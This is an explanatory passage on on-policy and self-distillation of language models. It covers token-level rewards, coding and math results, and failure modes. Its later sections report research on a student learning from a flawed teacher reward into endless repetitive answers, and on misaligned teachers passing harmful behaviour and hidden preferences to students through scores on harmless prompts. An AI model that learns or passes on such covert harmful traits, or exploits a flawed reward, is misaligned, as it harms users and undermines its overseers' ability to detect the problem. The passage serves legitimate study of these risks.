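A higher-scoring teacher may still improve the student very little. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher needs abilities the student did not encounter in its own training.

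### A model as its own teacher

A developer with no stronger model can use the current model as its own teacher by giving it extra information. In this method, called self-distillation, the student first answers a question without that information. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in the answer with the information in its prompt, and the change in each token's probability becomes that token's reward.

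Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback f, such as an error message, a failed test or a correct solution from another of the student's own attempts. The credit for a token is

A = log( π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) / π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) )

In one example, a prompt asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the student writes one whose output includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model gives a lower probability to the code that extends the range to n. If the probability of a token there falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its reward is −2.20. The rest of the code gets rewards near zero.

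The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Self-distillation reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO and 27.9% before training. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many sampled answers. The feedback came from half of each problem's tests and accuracy was measured on all of them, so the result shows how well the model learned the problems it trained on.

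GRPO learned only from whether an answer passed, while self-distillation also had the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues tested a version of self-distillation that gave every token in an answer the same credit, the average for that answer. It did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO, which suggests that both the feedback and giving each token its own credit helped. After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% when the feedback was only error messages and test results, 42.6% when it was only correct solutions, and 48.3% when it included both.

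The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small on the smallest Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher also has to change slowly. When the latest student served directly as the teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 50.6% with a teacher held close to the original model.

Other versions put a full reference solution in the teacher's prompt. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out that this gives a reward at every token even when all the sampled answers are wrong, whereas GRPO provides no learning signal in that case. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that self-distillation made five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models worse on long chains of thought. This may be because a teacher with the solution in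 its prompt is less likely to check its work or try alternatives, so it penalises tokens that begin those steps. The student doesn't have the solution and may need them. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that extra information becomes riskier the more of the solution it reveals.

### Behaviour, not quality

The token reward depends on how the teacher writes and doesn't take into account whether the answer is right. For example, an unusual but valid step earns −3.00 if the student gives it a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.01, while a familiar but wrong step earns +0.69 if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) reports that the total reward was misleading in this way for a substantial share of answers throughout training. Its remedy is to check whether each final answer is correct and drop the answers whose total reward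 conflicts with the result of that check.

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means the student's behavior is desirable by the teacher's standard. This is true at the exact minimum, where the two models produce the same text. But training may never reach that minimum, as Cui and colleagues showed by distilling Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table gives results on three years of AIME exams.

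| Model | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher almost never wrote endless, repetitive answers, but it scored them highly when the student wrote them, probably because repeated text is easy to predict. If the first token of a loop is penalized 5 points and the next 8,000 about zero, the average penalty is only 0.0006 per token. The training curves looked normal throughout. Leaving cut-off answers out of the updates raised average accuracy by about 3 points, and a period of imitation before distillation also reduced the problem.

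A teacher's undesirable traits can pass to the student even if the student is never given any text the teacher wrote. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) used teachers that had been fine-tuned to give harmful answers on one narrow kind of task, such as medical advice. The students started from the original, well-behaved model. The prompts were harmless and covered many other topics. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then gave coherent but harmful answers in tests.

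| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 6.7% |
| Teachers | 83.3% |
| Students that imitated the teachers' filtered text | 57.6% |
| Students after on-policy distillation | 67.2% |
| Students after on-policy distillation on mathematics problems | 24.5% |

In another test, the researchers removed harmful student answers before every update, discarding 15% to 20% of the samples. The students still became just as harmful. The teacher's scores on harmless text were therefore enough to shift the students' behaviour, so the training was not simply reinforcing occasional bad answers.

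Arbitrary preferences spread in the same way. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), teacher models that had a preference for one animal passed that preference to students built from the same base model after scoring about 5,000 of the students' own texts.

The effect also works in the other direction. When Askin and colleagues used a well-behaved teacher to train students that had learned to give harmful answers, their rate of such answers fell almost to that of the original model.
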